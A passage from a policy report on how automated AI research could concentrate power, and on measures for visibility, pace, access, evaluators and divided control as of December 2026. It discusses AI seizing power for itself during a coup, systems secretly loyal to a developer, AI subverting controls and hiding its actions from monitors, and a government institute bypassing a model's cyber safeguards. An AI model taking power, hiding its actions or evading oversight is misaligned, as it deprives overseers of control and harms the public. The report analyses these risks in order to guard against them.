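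Someone using AI to stage a coup would be especially exposed to the risk that the AI takes power for itself. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it. The soldiers, officials and engineers who might refuse to help are also the people who might notice the AI behaving strangely, so getting rid of them would make it easier for the AI to take over.

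Fear of that outcome could discourage an attempt. Hadshar suggests that power-seeking people may hesitate to use AI that could turn on them, and that companies and governments may deploy less of it if they doubt its reliability. A head of government has a lot to lose. Someone who expects to lose power anyway, or believes a rival is about to act, may be more willing to take the risk.

The person who appears to be in charge may also be wrong about whom the systems serve. A president could order an automated army, believing it was loyal to the presidency, when its developer had secretly made it loyal to the company. A foreign government could also have hacked the army and taken control of it. If the AI had its own aims and could act on them, the president, the company and the foreign government could all lose power to it.

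## Proposals for keeping power spread

The argument that automated research could cause a sudden shift in power needs all five of its premises, so a policy could block that route by making any one of them false. The most drastic proposals would stop AI from becoming able to do most research work. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Most other proposals accept that AI will do research. Limits on pace would slow the growth of AI research effort and the progress it brings. Wider access would keep one actor from having far better AI than everyone else. Reporting duties and checks on use address the last premise, that a lead turns into power before others can respond.

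### Visibility

Outsiders can respond to faster research only if they know about it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find no systematic reporting on how much research AI companies have automated, how much compute AI-directed experiments use, or how much AI's own ideas improve models.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen indicators and recommends using them together, because none is reliable alone. The table lists six, with one way each could mislead.

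| Indicator | What a change could mean | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research spending that goes on capital instead of staff | AI is replacing researchers | Experiments may simply need more chips |
| Division of compute between uses | More of it runs AI researchers | The extra agents may achieve little |
| Number of human researchers | Fewer people could notice misconduct | A company may hire more people as AI makes them more productive |
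| How researchers spend their time | People check AI's work instead of doing their own | Long hours of checking do not guarantee good checking |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | People are giving up control | Staff may approve AI's advice without reading it |
| Incidents in which AI subverts controls | Oversight is failing | AI that hides its actions better would lower the count |

Knowing how a company divides its compute would be especially useful for judging the strength of the feedback loop, which depends partly on how much the company spends on running AI researchers.

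Companies regard some of these figures as trade secrets, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. But totals can hide the fact that one company is pulling ahead. If five equally large companies each automate 10 percent of their research and one then jumps to 60 percent, the industry average rises only to 20 percent.

Reporting could also backfire. Rivals might race if they saw proof that automated research works, and a foreign government could use that proof to time its sabotage. Better data might not settle the argument either, because CSET found at its workshop that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works and may interpret the same figures differently. Governments would need to decide beforehand which figures should trigger a response.

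### What the law requires on internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply to AI developers' internal use of their own models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the two laws as they stood in January 2026, before New York settled its final text. Both require large frontier developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from this use, review these assessments before using a model "extensively internally", and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. New York also requires developers to register, while California protects some employees who report dangers.

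Neither law defines "extensively". Regulators receive summaries instead of test results and cannot independently check them. Each company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose, so many small improvements could add up to a large one without triggering a report. Even the quarterly summaries could arrive too late, because on the 17-month path described earlier, AI software improves about 15-fold in the last three months.

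The EU's AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most frontier models used internally, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls this an open question. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They also agree to update their reports when the model's abilities change materially, for example because it gains tools or compute. But they set their own levels of acceptable risk and judge for themselves whether a change is material.

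These rules all focus on catastrophic accidents and misuse. A company could probably comply with them all without revealing that its research had doubled in speed or that only three executives could direct its AI researchers.

### Pace

A government could limit how much AI capabilities may rise in a given period, or let a company continue only once it has adequate safety measures. Chan and colleagues list both options. If a rule limited everyone to doubling software quality once every 4.5 months, the software of a leader 4.5 months ahead would stay only twice as good as its follower's. On the 17-month path, it would become 30 times as good. The rule would limit the leader's advantage even if followers never caught up.

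A pause would be hard to enforce, since there is no agreed measure of the quality of AI software and a company could keep its improvements private. It would also delay benefits such as new medicines. And it might make the problem worse later, because hardware would keep accumulating. If the hardware for running models grew 2.5-fold during a one-year pause, research would restart with 2.5 times as many AI researchers as before.

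Calls for restraint grew during 2026. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. In September, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "slower pace" in developing advanced models. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others.

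A company can admit evaluators on its own without weakening its position much, but if it slows down alone, it loses its lead to a rival. In Gan's scenario, the leader could stop for a year before a follower caught up, or for a little over four months if both had equal compute. A careful leader could therefore pause briefly to fix a safety problem, but if it paused for long, a rival would overtake it and the race would continue.

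Companies could agree to slow down together, though they might need an exemption from competition law. An agreement between countries would need inspectors who could tell whether a data centre was doing forbidden research or serving customers. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare tools for checking compliance before they need them. Limits on pace could backfire if a government used them to favour one company.

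### Access

Sharing AI more widely would directly narrow the capability gap. Chan and colleagues suggest buying AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government, and giving citizens and civil society timely access to systems for detecting, documenting and contesting unlawful uses of AI. A legislature with its own AI could test a ministry's economic forecasts, and a court could search thousands of automated decisions for a pattern of abuse. Wider access would have helped in Hadshar's story about Apex, where the president relied on the company's own systems for advice.

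Sharing with competitors would do more to narrow a lead. Suppose a law required a company to sell access to a new model within a month of first using it internally. If rivals could then do equally good research with it, they would lag by at most about a month. On the 17-month path, that would limit the leader's advantage to 3.4 times. But a month may be too short for safety tests, and a company that had to share each advance so quickly would have less reason to pay for it. Rivals without enough compute would also gain little.

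Wide access also helps attackers. If one user in a million would use a model to try to kill large numbers of people, there would be about 100 such people among 100 million users, but probably none among 10,000 staff of courts, legislatures and other public bodies. Giving capable AI to institutions that check power is therefore much safer than giving it to everyone, although it would give spies and thieves more places to steal it from.

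The danger of wide access also depends on the capability. In computer security, defenders can use the same AI as attackers to find and repair flaws, and can distribute repairs quickly. In biology, a virus spreads by itself, but defenders have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. The case for releasing advanced cyber tools after defenders have had a head start is therefore stronger than the case for releasing detailed help with dangerous viruses.

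Under selective access, someone has to choose who gets access. If the developer or the president chooses, they may exclude people who would oppose them. A law could instead name the recipients in advance, such as the highest court, each large party in the legislature and the public auditor.

### One project or several

Governments could also influence how many organisations build frontier AI. In November 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a national programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people. Others have suggested an international project in which several countries would share control and results.

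A single project would have no domestic rival to race against, so it could slow down when its systems looked unsafe. It would also be easier to guard. If thieves have an independent 10 percent chance each year of stealing the best model from any one project, their chance of at least one success in a year is 41 percent with five projects (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with 10 percent with one. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of a single project, because thieves would concentrate on it and one theft would give them everything.

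But merging projects would make the leading project larger. Combining the five American developers compared earlier would have created a project with 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI had in December 2025. If thinking were the only input to research, the merged project could have done research about 2.6 times as fast as OpenAI (3.5^0.75). A national project might therefore end the race among American developers but widen the gap between the project and everyone outside it, including other countries.

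A single national project would remove the people best placed to check its claims. With several developers, a government can ask a second company whether the first one's advice makes sense, and an engineer who refuses an order can find work elsewhere. Someone who gained control of one developer would still face the others, whereas someone who gained control of a national project would control all the country's frontier AI, possibly along with its army.

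An international project could avoid that concentration if no country could direct it alone. But it would be hard to get the country ahead in AI to join, because it would have to give up its lead. Countries behind would have to trust that the leader had no secret programme. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control the most dangerous atomic facilities, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

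Having several projects seems more likely to keep power spread while none is far ahead. If one were 30 times ahead, the others would offer little protection, and competition might already have pushed all of them to neglect safety. Governments could keep several developers but subject them all to the same inspectors and limits on how fast they can advance. That would preserve some rivalry, but whoever controlled the inspectors would have power over every company.

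### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company, where they can watch models in training and question staff. They could find problems that tests of a finished model miss. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes researchers who doubt that such tests reveal much about a model's behaviour in other settings. Outside testers may also lack access when they need it. Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way around the safeguards on GPT-5.5's cyber abilities. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not verify the final version.

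After Amodei's pledge in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would also give evaluators the same access as an employee. A dispute followed over what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that both companies had sought significant control because they feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

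Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator that depends on the company it assesses for income could make weak oversight look strong.

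On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests and cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.

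These are serious investigations, but thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits whom they can interview. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. In October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

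The agreements mostly concern whether AI systems disobey the company. To protect against a takeover by the company's leaders, evaluators would also have to ask who gives the systems orders, who can use versions without safeguards, and whether anyone has trained the systems to have a secret loyalty.

### AI that refuses, and divided control

AI could also refuse to take part in a takeover. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI to follow the law and publishing the documents that set out how it should behave. Developers would have to train systems to recognise unlawful orders, and independent testers would try to trick the systems into obeying such orders.

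Automated soldiers would find it difficult to refuse only unlawful orders, because even courts often need months to decide what is lawful. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to remove the president who had declared martial law, but automated soldiers would have had to decide that night whether to obey him. A narrow rule, such as stopping enforcement of martial law once the legislature votes to end it, would be much easier to follow. However, narrow rules leave gaps, and a leader with enough votes could change the law. AI that refused orders too readily could also leave a country defenceless if an enemy fooled it into treating a lawful order as a crime.

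Under divided control, the law could require several institutions that do not answer to one another to approve the largest uses of compute. Suppose three must agree, and each decides independently. If each has a 50 percent chance of refusing an improper request, one improper request in eight would get through. But if each also wrongly refused 10 percent of proper requests, about 27 percent of proper requests would be blocked.

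Data centre operators could share control over automated AI research, since many developers rent machines from them. Chan and colleagues propose working with operators on ways to pause particular AI research workloads. This would work best if operators could see what kind of work their machines were doing, and if the government could not use an emergency as an excuse to take sole control.

### Commitments and duties in December 2026

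By early December 2026, governments and companies had made many promises, but few of them were enforceable.

| Measure | State in early December 2026 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | California |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | New York, from that date |
| EU AI Act | In force, but coverage of internal use is uncertain | The European Commission |
| Embedded evaluators | First agreements signed | The parties to each agreement |
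| White House accord | Signed, with first deadlines on 31 December | Nobody |
| US–China dialogue | Agreed in September | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act | Bills before Congress | Nobody unless they pass |

President Trump signed the White House accord on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

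Signers of the AI accord met US administration officials on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. A committee of independent board members should review compliance by 31 January 2027. Publicly announced dates make it easier to notice a broken promise, but a company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty. The controls are meant partly to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, a test that an AI faithfully helping an executive take power would pass.

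The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release. They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. This channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it would not limit the speed of research.

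Bessent later said that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump says he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, which makes a binding agreement on the pace of AI development unlikely while he is in office.

Congress, where Democrats won both chambers in November, may pass binding law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for rules on frontier AI, but calls their scope and timing uncertain under a Republican president. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers. As introduced, it would also have stopped states from adding their own duties in these areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech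 Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors now proposes to let stricter state laws survive.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system after an incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face a $20 million daily penalty. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others. A developer could keep its most capable automated researchers for internal use, and the bill would give the department no power to stop them.
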